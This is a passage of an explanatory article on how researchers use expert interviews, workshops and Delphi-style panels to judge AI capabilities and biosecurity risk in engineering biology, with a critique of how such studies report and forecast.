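# Expert elicitation for assessing AI capabilities in biological engineering

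## What experts are asked about, and why they are asked

Expert elicitation collects judgements from people with relevant knowledge, using a stated procedure, where measurements are missing or incomplete. Formal methods arose in systems theory and decision analysis around the middle of the twentieth century, as Knol, Slottje and colleagues recount in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010). Bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN's climate panel later adopted them. Governments, research institutes and AI developers now use elicitation to learn what AI can do for engineering biology and what it may soon be able to do. They question biologists, machine-learning researchers and specialists in biosecurity, which aims to prevent the misuse of biology to cause harm.

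### Engineering biology and the AI used in it

Engineering biology, also called synthetic biology, means designing and building biological parts, systems or organisms for a purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, describes it as using engineering principles and systematic design tools to reprogram cells for a specific output. The product might be a yeast that makes a drug ingredient, or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that survives factory heat.

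Biological designs rarely work at the first attempt, so researchers repeat what they call the design-build-test-learn cycle. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), written by a committee of scientists for the US government, follows the cycle stage by stage. In the design stage, researchers decide what they want and use computer models to propose candidates, often as DNA or protein sequences. In the build stage, they turn those sequences into physical material, and in the test stage they check whether it behaves as intended. In the learn stage, they use the measurements to improve the next design. However good the computer model is, researchers still have to build and test their designs, because biological systems vary too much to skip those stages.

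Experts are asked about three kinds of AI, which enter this cycle at different points. A large language model (LLM) learns mainly from text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Scientists use LLMs mostly around the design stage, to summarise the literature and suggest hypotheses or experiments. Agents are LLMs given memory and outside tools so that they can carry out a series of steps. According to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, a researcher can now give a coding agent a general instruction and have it write, run and debug the code that specialist biology software needs.

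Biological AI tools learn from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, and they do much of the actual design work. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, while RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released in December 2025, generates new protein structures. Authors also call these programs biological design tools or AI-enabled biological tools, and they differ on which programs to include. The National Academies committee, for instance, left general-purpose chatbots out of its study, so its findings on "AI in the life sciences" do not cover ChatGPT.

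Automated laboratories are used in the build and test stages. Robots handle the liquids and take the measurements, either in facilities called biofoundries or in cloud laboratories, which accept instructions over the internet. NTI describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through Ginkgo Bioworks' automated facilities. The experts NTI consulted said that cloud laboratories automate particular workflows well but still cannot take on the range of tasks that a human researcher does.

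Users increasingly combine the three, which makes the experts' job harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and biological tools together may have capabilities that are not readily apparent when either is evaluated alone. An expert in protein design may therefore misjudge what an agent can do with a protein design program.

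### Four different questions

Industrial enzymes are a harmless example. Natural enzymes are often too slow or too unstable for factory use, or act on the wrong substance, as Hao, Liu and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* (2026). To improve enzymes faster, Singh, Lane and colleagues combined machine learning and LLMs with a robotic biofoundry in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*. The user supplies the sequence of an existing protein and a measurable score of its performance. In its summary of the results for two enzymes, CABBI (2025), a US bioenergy research centre, reported four rounds of engineering in four weeks, with fewer than 500 variants built and measured for each enzyme. It also reported a 26-fold gain in activity for one of them, a phytase, which farmers use in animal feed.

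Someone who asks whether AI can engineer enzymes may be asking what a system can do now. That is a question about capability, and its answer holds only under stated conditions. Singh and colleagues started with a working enzyme, a number to optimise and access to a biofoundry. Without those conditions, the answer changes. In an earlier NTI report, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran looked at programs that generate proteins from a request in ordinary language, and found that the resulting enzymes did not always function and were often less efficient than natural ones. Experts who disagree may just have different tasks in mind. Even descriptions of the same platform differ. Singh and colleagues wrote that theirs removes the need for human intervention, whereas Hao and colleagues count the most advanced platforms, including this one, as still needing people to set them up, deal with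 errors and validate results.

A questioner may instead want to know what AI will do by a given date. Hao and colleagues grade enzyme-engineering systems from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, where the whole cycle runs without them, and place the best current platforms between Levels 3 and 4. "Will any laboratory run a Level 5 system before 2030?" is a usable forecasting question if someone settles beforehand what evidence would count. Looser predictions are harder to judge. Teran expects LLMs to manage biological workflows at or above the level of human experts within two to five years, but two careful readers could disagree in 2031 about whether that had happened.

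Experts are also asked how much the system helps a particular person. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use. The enzyme platform has an interface meant for scientists who cannot program. Tianhao Yu, one of its developers, told the Illinois News Bureau that they "just need to use English to describe their needs". A bench scientist who cannot program could gain a lot. A protein engineer who already writes programs for this work might save some time, and a person without access to a laboratory would get only a list of sequences.

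Uplift also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as recognising from the look of a sample that something has gone wrong. A model can score well on written biology questions without giving its user any of that skill. In a randomised trial, LLMs gave novices no statistically significant gain in laboratory work, and NTI takes this to suggest that tacit knowledge was still a real barrier in mid-2025.

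Risk depends on much besides the model. A new enzyme might lose its activity in a full-sized tank, or its dust might irritate workers' lungs, and the likelihood of irritation depends on the factory's ventilation as well as the enzyme's design. The risk of deliberate misuse depends on even more outside factors, including who wants to do harm, what else they have, and which safeguards stand in their way. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked experts for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic, the median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that LLMs had reached certain capabilities. The second figure is a conditional forecast, meaning that it estimates the probability of an epidemic if LLMs have those capabilities, and it is not evidence that they have them or will.

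In public discussion, people tend to confuse these questions. They take a good exam result as evidence that a model helps novices, and then that it endangers the public, without examining the steps in between. Similarly, for AI-generated designs, the Congressional Research Service points out that nobody knows whether a sequence has practical value or poses a hazard until someone has made and tested it.

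### Why ask experts at all

Experts are asked partly because AI capabilities change quickly. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* explains in its introduction that capability gains often outpace the peer-reviewed literature and appear first in model releases, preprints (papers posted before peer review), product launches and benchmark results. People who use the systems every week have seen things that no journal has published yet. Journals may never publish some of it, because companies such as Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models. Experts' knowledge also goes out of date. NTI closed its spring 2026 scan to new material at the beginning of April, then had to add a supplement because Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models that month.

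The second reason to ask experts is that some questions concern future models, which nobody can test yet. Analysts can extend a trend in test scores, but somebody still has to judge whether the trend will last and what a higher score would mean in a laboratory. In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many such studies on climate and energy, cautions that a person can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it. Morgan has most confidence in expert judgement on questions of fact that rest on empirical science and well-validated models, and less as the outcome depends more on how individuals and societies behave. By that standard, an enzyme engineer is well placed to estimate next year's gains in enzyme activity, less well placed to say how much a novice would benefit, and worse placed still to say whether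 anyone will misuse the technology. Unfortunately, misuse is also the hardest of the three to measure, so it is where judgement is most needed.

Finally, some tests are too dangerous or require too many resources. Someone would have to make an AI-designed organism to test directly whether it was harmful, but experts can reason from safe comparisons instead. Trials with human participants avoid that danger, but they need laboratories, supervision and time, and developers keep releasing models while a trial runs. The bench trial with novices tested systems from mid-2025, and NTI was still citing it in spring 2026 as some of the best evidence available.

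Elicitation is not a cheap replacement for experiments, as Morgan says plainly. He would use it when a decision must be made before the science can be done. Knol and colleagues likewise regard the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, which can serve as a basis for policy until further research is available.

### The choices behind every study

Some definitions of expert elicitation are broader than others. Morgan uses the term for carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process, often expressed as a probability distribution, which shows how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. Knol and colleagues also include qualitative results, such as a list of assumptions or a diagram of causes. Much of the work on AI and biology, including NTI's interviews, fits their broader definition better. Under both definitions, elicitation follows a stated procedure,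 which distinguishes it from informally asking a few colleagues.

Practitioners whom Knol and colleagues cite recommend a panel of at least six experts and see little benefit in more than twelve. Morgan wants the panel to include every major school of thought, rather than the representative sample a pollster would look for. For AI and biology, that means choosing people from several disciplines, few of whom know all of them. Knol and colleagues also advise choosing experts without a strong commitment to a particular outcome, but the people who know unreleased models best tend to work for the companies that make them, and so may have a stake in the result.

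Choosing what to ask experts is difficult, partly because they interpret the same words differently. When Morgan had senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they attached to it varied by a factor of about ten thousand. First answers are also unreliable. In Morgan's teaching example, a colleague says that a drive to the airport could take 45 minutes at most, then remembers a trip of 60 minutes, and settles on 65 after more questions. Interviewers therefore ask about the extremes first and the best estimate last, so that it does not pull the other answers towards it. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also recommends asking about things that experts might observe directly. "How many of 100 AI-designed variants will outperform the original enzyme?" is a better question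 than "How good is AI at enzyme design?"

Organisers also choose whether participants interact. In a group, experts can share knowledge and clear up misunderstandings, but influential members may dominate and everyone may feel some pressure to agree. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, a review of methods for tracing foodborne disease, points out that keeping experts anonymous and apart makes their answers more independent. However, the organisers then cannot check that everybody understood the questions. The Delphi method is a compromise in which participants answer anonymously in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own.

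There is no agreed way to combine experts' answers. Surveys often report a median, and committees usually write a joint text. Morgan prefers to show the whole range, because when experts hold different theories of how the science works, a combined figure may represent nobody's opinion. Teran's interviewees split in this way over AI models of genomes. Some thought the models revolutionary and others found them underwhelming, so an average of "moderately impressive" would have misreported both groups.

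Someone should also check the report before it appears. NTI sends its draft findings to a working group of specialists, who comment and point out gaps. Reviewers can catch a factual mistake or a missing point of view, but they cannot verify a forecast. They also cannot always rely on proven methods, since *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical evidence to support recommendations on almost all the choices an organiser faces.

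Studies of AI and biology combine these choices in five main designs. In an interview study, researchers question experts individually and write up where they agree and differ. A workshop brings experts together to compare views, rank coming developments or draw up a roadmap. An expert committee meets over several months, hears evidence and agrees on a report, which outside specialists review before publication. In a probability survey, participants give numerical estimates of how likely certain events are, which others can check against what happens. In a rating exercise, experts use a fixed scale to score particular biological AI tools or models' answers.

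## Interview studies

An interview study is the simplest of the five designs to set up. Researchers write an interview guide, a list of topics and questions, and take experts through it one at a time. In a structured interview, everyone gets much the same questions, so their answers are easier to compare. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher starts from the guide but follows whatever the expert knows most about. Afterwards, some researchers write up the points that recurred or seemed most important. Others code the answers by choosing a set of themes and counting how many interviewees raised each one.

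### NTI's interviews in 2023

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) draws on structured interviews with more than 30 people who worked on AI, biology, biotechnology, biosecurity or the governance of new technologies. NTI published the report that October, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. The authors discussed their preliminary findings with interviewees and other experts at an online workshop in August, but did not seek a consensus. They wrote the recommendations themselves and warned that the experts might not share them.

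The interviewers asked experts three groups of questions about capability. The first covered what the main technologies could do, where their limits lay and how this would change over the next few years. The second covered which important unsolved problems AI might solve within two to five years. The third covered what AI would let people do faster or with less expertise, and whether and how it would lower the barriers to entry for engineering living systems. Asking how was useful because readers can still check an expert's reasoning years later, even when the expert gave no date.

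The interviewees thought well of LLMs as teaching aids. Several believed a newcomer could use one to quickly reach the understanding of an undergraduate, or even a doctoral student. Some academics said their students often used LLMs for studying and assignments. When the interviewees themselves asked more technical questions, they found the answers imprecise or inaccurate. They did not expect the LLMs of the time to offer much new insight into biology.

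The interviewees disagreed more about laboratory work. Many pointed out that LLMs could help to plan experiments, suggest why one had failed and write programs for laboratory robots, which would reduce the skill a user needs. Some doubted that LLMs were much better for this than a search engine or a video of somebody doing the work. They also disagreed about hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to state false information convincingly. Some of the AI experts thought that developers would greatly reduce it within five years.

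Protein design tools were well ahead of other biological AI tools. Users reported success rates of 20 to 50 percent in their most successful design tasks. Tools for larger systems, such as the chains of chemical reactions by which yeast makes a useful product, were less mature. According to the report, this was because researchers had plenty of data on protein structures but much less on what sequences do in a living cell, and because mistakes compound as a design grows. In a hypothetical design with five parts that each independently have a 50 percent chance of working, all five would work about 3 percent of the time.

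Users of these tools had to describe what they wanted in technical terms, sometimes down to the position of individual atoms. Some interviewees expected this to become easier, especially once chatbots could pass on requests in ordinary language. Some also thought that within five years the tools would design sequences and functions unlike those in nature, because faster rounds of building and testing would produce more data to learn from. Others were less sure about the timing, and many expected progress mainly where funding was plentiful and laboratories could generate data quickly.

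According to the report, scientists had already tried AI at every stage of research, from reading papers to interpreting results, and had fully automated some work in chemistry. Work with living systems was harder to automate because laboratory robots had trouble with thick liquids, unfamiliar equipment and mammalian cells, and somebody had to adjust them for each new organism. Carter and colleagues thought it unclear if or when AI would make full automation possible.

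It is often hard to tell which of these points came from an interview. Carter and colleagues say they drew heavily on the experts' opinions, but they mix these with published research. Their passage on the difficulties of robots mentions neither an expert nor a publication, so several roboticists may have raised the problem of thick liquids, or the authors may have already known about it.

The interviewees also disagreed about risk. Nearly all raised the possibility that someone could use an LLM to learn how to cause harm with biology, but they disagreed about how much this would add to an internet search and how far an LLM could make up for a lack of tacit knowledge. Some worried more about biological AI tools, which fewer people could use but which might produce designs more harmful than anything in nature. Few were worried about automated science. Much of this disagreement is about what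 currently stops people from misusing biology. LLMs matter a great deal if the main obstacle is a lack of information, but much less if it is a lack of practical skill, materials and laboratories.

### How the 2023 expectations have turned out

Some of the interviewees in 2023 expected AI to take over more steps of scientific research in the near future, and it has. The clearest case is the 36,000 experiments that GPT-5 designed and ran at Ginkgo Bioworks. The report's caution has also held up. The experts whom NTI consulted in spring 2026 still regarded physical laboratory work as a significant constraint, and said that automation had not yet brought the transformation some people had anticipated.

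A more precise forecast would have separated them, such as a 2023 forecast of whether an AI system would plan and run at least 10,000 biology experiments before 2026 without a person choosing any of the experiments. "More steps will become automated" has no such threshold, and even "full automation" is ambiguous. Carter and colleagues describe Adam, a robot from 2009 that discovered what certain yeast genes do and needed people only to refill its supplies and remove its waste. Adam met a generous definition of full automation 14 years before the interviews.

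Later evidence contradicts the experts' low opinion of LLMs' technical answers, at least for written questions. In March 2026, Teran reported that leading LLMs outperformed human experts on a virology benchmark, even in the experts' own specialities. The doubts about laboratory work are better supported. In a post introducing the spring scan, Teran (2026) summarises early uplift studies as showing that AI did not yet significantly help novices with hands-on tasks but substantially helped with computational biology. The people who compared LLMs to search engines in 2023 therefore seem to have been roughly right about laboratory work, for the models tested so far, but wrong about work done on a computer.

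The expectation about designs unlike those in nature is difficult to judge because nobody specified how different from nature a design had to be. Teran describes how the developers of Evo, an AI model of genomes, used it to design 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, of which 16 were viable. This could count as a success, achieved with three years of the five-year window remaining. A sceptic could object that these were new versions of an existing virus with a very small genome, and that about 95% of them failed.

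Multiple experts did give a date for one expectation, saying that powerful new Nvidia computer chips could bring a significant jump in LLM capabilities in early 2024. This is still hard to score because nobody named a test or said how big a jump would be significant. The experts also said only that a jump was possible, so they would not have been wrong if capabilities had not improved in 2024. Scoring a forecast requires a clearly defined event, a deadline and a probability, and experts in the 2023 interviews rarely gave more than one of the three.

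### The half-yearly horizon scans

NTI has since begun interviewing experts regularly for horizon scans, which are structured searches for developments expected within a set period. It plans to publish one every six months, consulting about 10 to 20 experts each time and inviting earlier participants back alongside new ones. For the first scan, published in March 2026, Teran drew on interviews and other contact with 21 experts from academia, industry and policy in late 2025. The spring scan followed soon after but doesn't give the number of people interviewed. As of late August 2026, NTI's collection contained only these two scans.

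Inviting the same experts back makes it possible to see whether they have changed their minds. If a new group is more optimistic than the last, the reason may just be that different people answered. However, NTI reports what "experts" thought in each scan without saying how many had taken part before or whether any of them had revised an opinion. Returning participants may also make successive scans look more consistent than the field really is.

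Teran expected AI agents to become much better at using biological tools within 6 to 18 months, with data analysis improving sooner than the design of new proteins or organisms. New protein and genome models would produce more accurate designs, so researchers would need fewer laboratory tests. Automated laboratories would spread and move towards operating with no people in the room. Teran also expected closed-loop systems, which make a design, test it and use the result to improve the next one without waiting for a scientist.

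Teran expected that within two to five years, LLMs would manage biological workflows as well as human experts do, and researchers would have programming languages for biology. A researcher would specify a function, and AI systems would design a suitable protein or genetic circuit and have an automated laboratory make it. Models would also start to request the experimental data they lack. Teran expected models to still do poorly when the function a researcher wants is too far from anything in their training data.

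These forecasts improve on the 2023 ones because they have time windows. They still have no probabilities, and many rely on the word "likely", which Morgan's science advisers interpreted in very different ways. Teran sets out to describe the next three years, but the windows skip the period between 18 months and two years and extend to five years.

In the spring scan, NTI concludes that the trajectory from the winter continues "largely as expected". This is weak evidence that the forecasts were good, because the spring interviews ended at the beginning of April, within about a month of the first scan's publication and before most of the 6-to-18-month period had begun. Teran had predicted much closer integration of agents with biological tools, but some of the spring experts noted a pause in connecting LLMs to outside tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. In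 April, after the interviews had ended, OpenAI released a biology model with connections to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, which NTI mentions in its late addition.

Forecasts for closed-loop systems can shift easily when the terms are loose. In the winter scan, Teran expected these systems within 6 to 18 months. In the spring scan, NTI describes the Ginkgo experiments as a closed-loop workflow, which suggests that such systems already exist, but it puts continuous cycles of design, testing and model retraining two to five years away. NTI warns that these cycles could lead to compounding gains that would be hard to reverse. In the accompanying post, Teran expects closed-loop systems with those same compounding gains "in the coming months". Model retraining may explain the difference, but a policymaker who read only the post would expect these systems much sooner than one who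 read the scan.

The scans are more useful for understanding why experts disagree. Interviewees for the first scan disagreed about how impressive genome models are. Teran thinks these models are about as accurate as the original AlphaFold in some areas, and that nobody has yet fully shown what they can and cannot do. Participants were comparing the models with what they had hoped for, which may explain part of the disagreement.

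The experts disagreed more deeply about what holds biological AI back. Some argued that "we have all the data points we need" and only lack a system smart enough to connect them, while others considered current biological data too messy and incomplete for AI to make great leaps. If the first group is right, a better general model could bring sudden progress in biology, but if the second is right, progress will depend on how fast laboratories can produce good measurements. In the discussion of trends, Teran treats data as a significant bottleneck without qualification, and mentions the experts who disagree only in a later section.

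Later evidence has not settled whether data or methods matter more. NTI reports that Isomorphic Labs attributed large gains in its drug design system to both private data and private methods, so outsiders cannot tell which contributed more. It is also unclear whether specialised programs will keep outperforming large general models. NTI cites a November 2025 benchmarking study in which specialised models were better at predicting how active a gene is, but adds that extra training on the task might close the gap, which an experiment could test.

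### Turning interviews into percentages

For *Generative AI for Biosciences*, Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) held 130 semi-structured video interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each over ten weeks. They report that about 76% of the experts were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology. They sometimes call their work a survey, but this figure comes from the interviews, not a questionnaire.

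The researchers interviewed 43 people from industry, 41 academics, 29 government staff and 17 people from policy organisations. They sought a range of roles, disciplines and viewpoints, which is sensible for interviews, but they do not explain where they looked for people, how many they invited or how many declined. Most of the institutions they name are American. The 76% figure therefore applies only to these 130 people and cannot be used to estimate the share of all experts who are concerned.

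The five core questions in the interview guide were about what risks or concerns interviewees saw where AI meets synthetic biology, how well current biosecurity practices deal with them, what gaps exist, which interventions are most needed, and what role the interviewee's own sector should play. None was about what AI systems can currently do. People asked for "emerging risks or concerns" will also usually think of one, so a high level of concern is not surprising.

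The coding further weakens the figure. Zhang and colleagues scored each interview on four themes: misuse of AI, the adequacy of current screening of DNA orders, support for functional screening, and the need for governance. Companies that make DNA to order currently compare the requested sequences with known dangerous ones, whereas functional screening would try to predict what a sequence does. An interview scored 1 on a theme if the person made a substantive comment showing "support, engagement, or direct relevance", and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, an expert who explained in detail why the danger of misuse is exaggerated could score 1, while a score of 0 might mean that the expert disagreed or spent the whole conversation on something else. The figure is most safely read as showing that 99 of the 130 people had something substantial to say about misuse.

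Researchers who code interviews often have two people do it separately and compare the results, to see how much the coding depends on individual judgement. Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing this. Their rule is so broad that a second coder might well have arrived at different totals.

The paper also misreports some of its results. It states that 91.8% of the people who emphasised misuse also found current screening inadequate. This cannot be right, because 99 people emphasised misuse and only 61 found screening inadequate. The paper's own table shows 56 people in both groups, which is 57% of the 99 but 91.8% of the 61. The 91.8% therefore seems to be the share of people who found screening inadequate who also emphasised misuse, which is a much less striking result. The paper reverses two more percentages in the same way.

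| What the interviewees who raised misuse also said | Share as published | Share from the paper's own counts |
|---|---|---|
| Current screening is inadequate | 91.8% | 57% (56 of 99) |
| Functional screening is needed | 90.8% | 70% (69 of 99) |
| Governance should be stronger | 80.2% | 78% (77 of 99) |

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that interviewees from every sector considered today's screening tools and governance no longer sufficient. However, only 47% of interviewees held that view about screening, with a large gap between policy experts (82%) and industry (23%). The industry group included companies that make DNA and companies that screen it. They probably know the systems best, but they also have a commercial reason to defend them, so it is hard to say which group to believe.

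The interviewees' comments are more informative than the percentages, because a regulator could use any of them regardless of how many people made it. DNA companies that do not screen their orders cited high costs, technical limits and the complexity of the process. Providers of screening tools accepted that AI-edited pathogens were an emerging risk but doubted that entirely new ones were imminent, given the technology's current limits. Academics wanted checks that would not hold up obviously legitimate research.

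### Anonymity and vague counts

Interviewers also have to decide whether to name the experts. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects replies from biosecurity experts about whether recent advances in AI had changed their priorities. The organisation, which gives career advice, offered anonymity so that the experts would speak candidly, and it printed their replies one after another instead of summarising them. The experts were all at least mid-career and included government policymakers, foundation grantmakers and researchers. Some answered on a call and others in writing.

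Interviews give readers a much wider range of opinion than a typical report. One expert considered ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" for biosecurity and dismissed the idea that language models would widen access to dangerous biology, but took biological AI tools seriously enough to change priorities. Another thought that LLMs would reduce knowledge barriers faster than expected. A third thought biology was too messy for AI to master as it has mastered chess, but admitted that time could easily prove this wrong. A fourth had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist and was sceptical of the hype, but still found some of the new systems potentially very powerful. A one-sentence summary would probably omit these differences and report only that experts are divided.

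People who work for governments or depend on grants may have been blunter because they were anonymous, but readers cannot check anyone's expertise or interests. One contributor says they have not worked on the subject, and the others may differ just as much in what they know. 80,000 Hours also numbered the experts differently in each part of its series, so readers cannot trace one person's opinions from part to part. It held the interviews about a year before it published them. One expert refers to Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, which means that conversation took place before July 2024.

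Other organisations differ in how much they disclose about the experts they consulted. Carter and colleagues name 27 participants, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but do not attribute opinions to individuals. It is unclear which of the 27 gave interviews and which only attended the workshop. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US research network, named its interviewees in a paper on the same subject. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents and biological tools refers to "conversations with experts", which does not indicate how many people it spoke to.

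Even when an interview study reports how many people were interviewed, it usually doesn't report how many of them supported a particular finding. Carter and colleagues use "a few", "some", "several", "many", "most" and "nearly all" without defining them. Out of 30 people, "several" could mean four or ten. The total may also be the wrong denominator, since some findings concern only a subgroup and people who didn't comment on a topic may not have been asked about it. A statement about "experts familiar with current AI protein design tools" might rest on 15 people or on three.

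Details can also change as people repeat a finding. In one chapter, Carter and colleagues give 20 to 50 percent as the success rate that users reported for their best protein design tasks. In another, they turn this range into a standard for judging tools, writing that people consider a tool successful if 20 to 50 percent of its designs meet the criteria. Other publications are further removed from the interviews. CNTR Monitor, a German publication on technology and arms control, repeats that "several experts believe" LLMs can bring a complete newcomer to the level of a student. Like NTI, it does not say how many experts. When NTI announced a horizon scan, it wrote that AI tools were advancing "faster than many experts predicted", although neither of its scans contains earlier predictions for comparison.

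Zhang and colleagues' figures show that replacing every "several" with a percentage would not solve the problem, because the number of people who mention something in a free-flowing conversation depends on what the interviewer happened to ask. It would help to say how many people discussed a point, what kind of work they do and how many took each side. For instance, a report might say that nine of the twelve interviewees who design proteins expected a certain improvement within two years, two doubted it and one had no opinion. Readers could then judge how much weight to give this, knowing that twelve people do not represent the whole field.

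Interviewers in these studies did not ask for probabilities, and coding the interviews afterwards cannot recover them. For example, one of 80,000 Hours' experts said that work once expected to take decades might now be feasible in months or years, which could mean a 10% chance within two years or a 90% chance. The interviewer would have had to ask for a number at the time, for an event defined well enough that someone could later check whether it had happened.

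## Workshops, horizon-scan panels and roadmaps

Workshop participants hear each other's reasons and can reply to them, whereas experts in an interview study usually do not know what the others have said. If one interviewee finds genome models underwhelming and another thinks they are revolutionary, the researcher can only guess whether either would change their mind after hearing the other. Workshop organisers can also ask the group to criticise draft findings or choose priorities from everyone's suggestions.

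Groups also cause problems that individual interviews avoid. A doctoral student who uses an AI tool every day may know its faults better than the professor who runs the laboratory, but may not want to contradict the professor in front of possible funders. The first speaker can also anchor the discussion. If that person says that fully automated laboratories are five years away, others may adjust from that figure instead of starting with their own estimates. Organisers also influence the outcome by choosing which questions to discuss and for how long.

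### Workshops on AI and biology since 2023

At NTI's online workshop in August 2023, Carter and colleagues presented their interview findings and draft recommendations to the group. Interviewees could point out where they had been misunderstood, and the other experts were more likely to notice anything the interviewees had all missed. However, the authors do not say in their description of the method what they changed afterwards, so it is hard to know how much the workshop achieved.

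Later workshops focused more on how to respond to the risks. In February 2025, NTI and RAND, a US research institute, held one in Paris alongside the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on AI policy. Participants included policymakers and technical experts from the public and private sectors of advanced industrial economies. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that they wanted to move from broad scenarios to measurable indicators with "if–then" thresholds. For example, a developer might have to restrict access to a model if it passed a certain test.

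That recommendation assumes that passing the test indicates capabilities outside the test. Participants also called for new ways to assess risk and for safe proxy environments in which to try out AI tools, so they probably did not consider the existing tests good enough.

RAND's next workshop, held in Washington in January 2026 with Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, focused even more on solutions. The organisers divided 22 AI researchers, biotechnology leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and others into small teams to design ways to reduce risk at some point in the chain from an AI model's capabilities to weaknesses in infrastructure and governance. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams also identified how their proposals could fail, what they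 depended on and what trade-offs they involved. This makes the proposals more useful to a government that wants to act. But a team asked to reduce a risk has little reason to ask how large the risk is, so the proposals should not be read as showing that all 22 participants believed AI had made biology much more dangerous.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, did ask about the risks themselves when it gathered more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, funded the event and helped run it. Staff from the two organisations wrote three background papers for participants, including one on how to frame the risks. Such papers save time, but they make it harder to tell whether participants reached a common view independently or took it from the reading.

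The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports participants' views in a chapter called "What we heard", separate from its policy options, which participants did not necessarily endorse. Several participants thought that LLMs could make biological knowledge and troubleshooting available to more people. Others were more concerned that biological AI tools would extend what experts can do. A third group cautioned that tacit knowledge, variable experiments and limited data make it hard to say how quickly either would happen. The heading above this discussion states as fact that AI is lowering barriers, but the text says only that general-purpose models "may be" doing so.

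Participants agreed more about the lack of evidence. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The policy options therefore include a rapid programme to measure uplift and track it over time, as well as better screening of DNA orders. Workshop reports are also slow to appear. The Federation of American Scientists published its account seven months after the event, and RAND took as long to report on the Paris workshop. This makes workshops better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as which measurements are missing, than to questions about what the latest model can do.

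### A symposium on data

The UK government and the University of Edinburgh held the largest of these events, a two-day symposium on useful applications, in March 2026. More than 80 people attended from universities, companies, funding bodies and governments. *AI for Engineering Biology* (Boucsein, 2026) explains that few people are experts in both AI and engineering biology, so the organisers chose participants who could speak with authority about at least part of the subject.

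Participants worked in small groups on disease, food or biomanufacturing. They listed opportunities and placed them on a grid by value and feasibility. They then discussed whether AI could make an opportunity more valuable or easier to achieve, and what data they would need. On the second day, participants formed new groups and discussed cooperation between the UK and the US. The grid is a good way to begin because people have to say whether they doubt an opportunity's feasibility or its value.

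Many participants were unsure how much AI had done for research so far. They accepted that AlphaFold had helped predict protein structures, but did not think such models had greatly improved scientists' understanding of cause and effect in biology or led to commercial products. They wanted fully automated laboratories but thought the technology was not refined enough. Some saw little in AI beyond older machine learning and statistics, and participants in the disease group admitted to "some magical AI thinking". Boucsein attributes quotations only to "a panellist" or "a participant", so readers cannot tell whether a sceptical remark came from someone who builds AI models or someone who has rarely used one.

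The recommendations were mostly about data. Participants wanted researchers to agree on what makes biological data "AI-ready", share the results of failed experiments and collect much more data. They also wanted funding to last five years or more. They may well be right, but many of them would benefit from longer grants and more spending on data.

The agenda also pointed towards this answer. The organisers designed the symposium to test the claim that data must be generated and used differently before AI can reach its potential in engineering biology. The first day opened with talks and panels on subjects including AI-ready data, standards and measurement, and one of the tasks that followed was for each group to say what data it needed. Participants still raised imprecise gene editing and the lack of industrial sensors, and they might have said more about these problems if the organisers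 had asked what else was holding AI back.

The opening talks may also have caused some anchoring. Two experts introduced the disease session by describing what AI could make possible, and Boucsein observes that participants "largely echoed" the long-term opportunities the experts had described. Perhaps participants already agreed with the speakers. The organisers could have checked this by asking participants to list the opportunities they saw before the talks.

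The discussion was most informative where participants disagreed. Some wanted data that would improve understanding of fundamental biology, because they thought AI design tools depended on that understanding. Others replied that engineers can build things without it, so money should go into data from engineered organisms. A third approach was to let AI choose the measurements that would most improve its predictions, whether or not anyone understood the causes. A funder would spend differently under each approach, but an interviewer who spoke to the participants separately might have recorded only that they all wanted more data.

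### Scoring before and after discussion

The Delphi method uses anonymous rounds to let experts learn from each other with less social pressure. In its traditional form, the experts never meet. Two panels on the future of bioengineering used a variation in which participants scored issues privately, discussed them face to face and then scored them privately again.

Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, worked with 27 participants from the UK and the US, who reduced 70 issues to 34 and then to 20. Three years later, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated the exercise with 38 participants from six continents, half of whom had not taken part before. The second scan went as follows:

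1. Participants each submitted two to five issues that they considered novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83.
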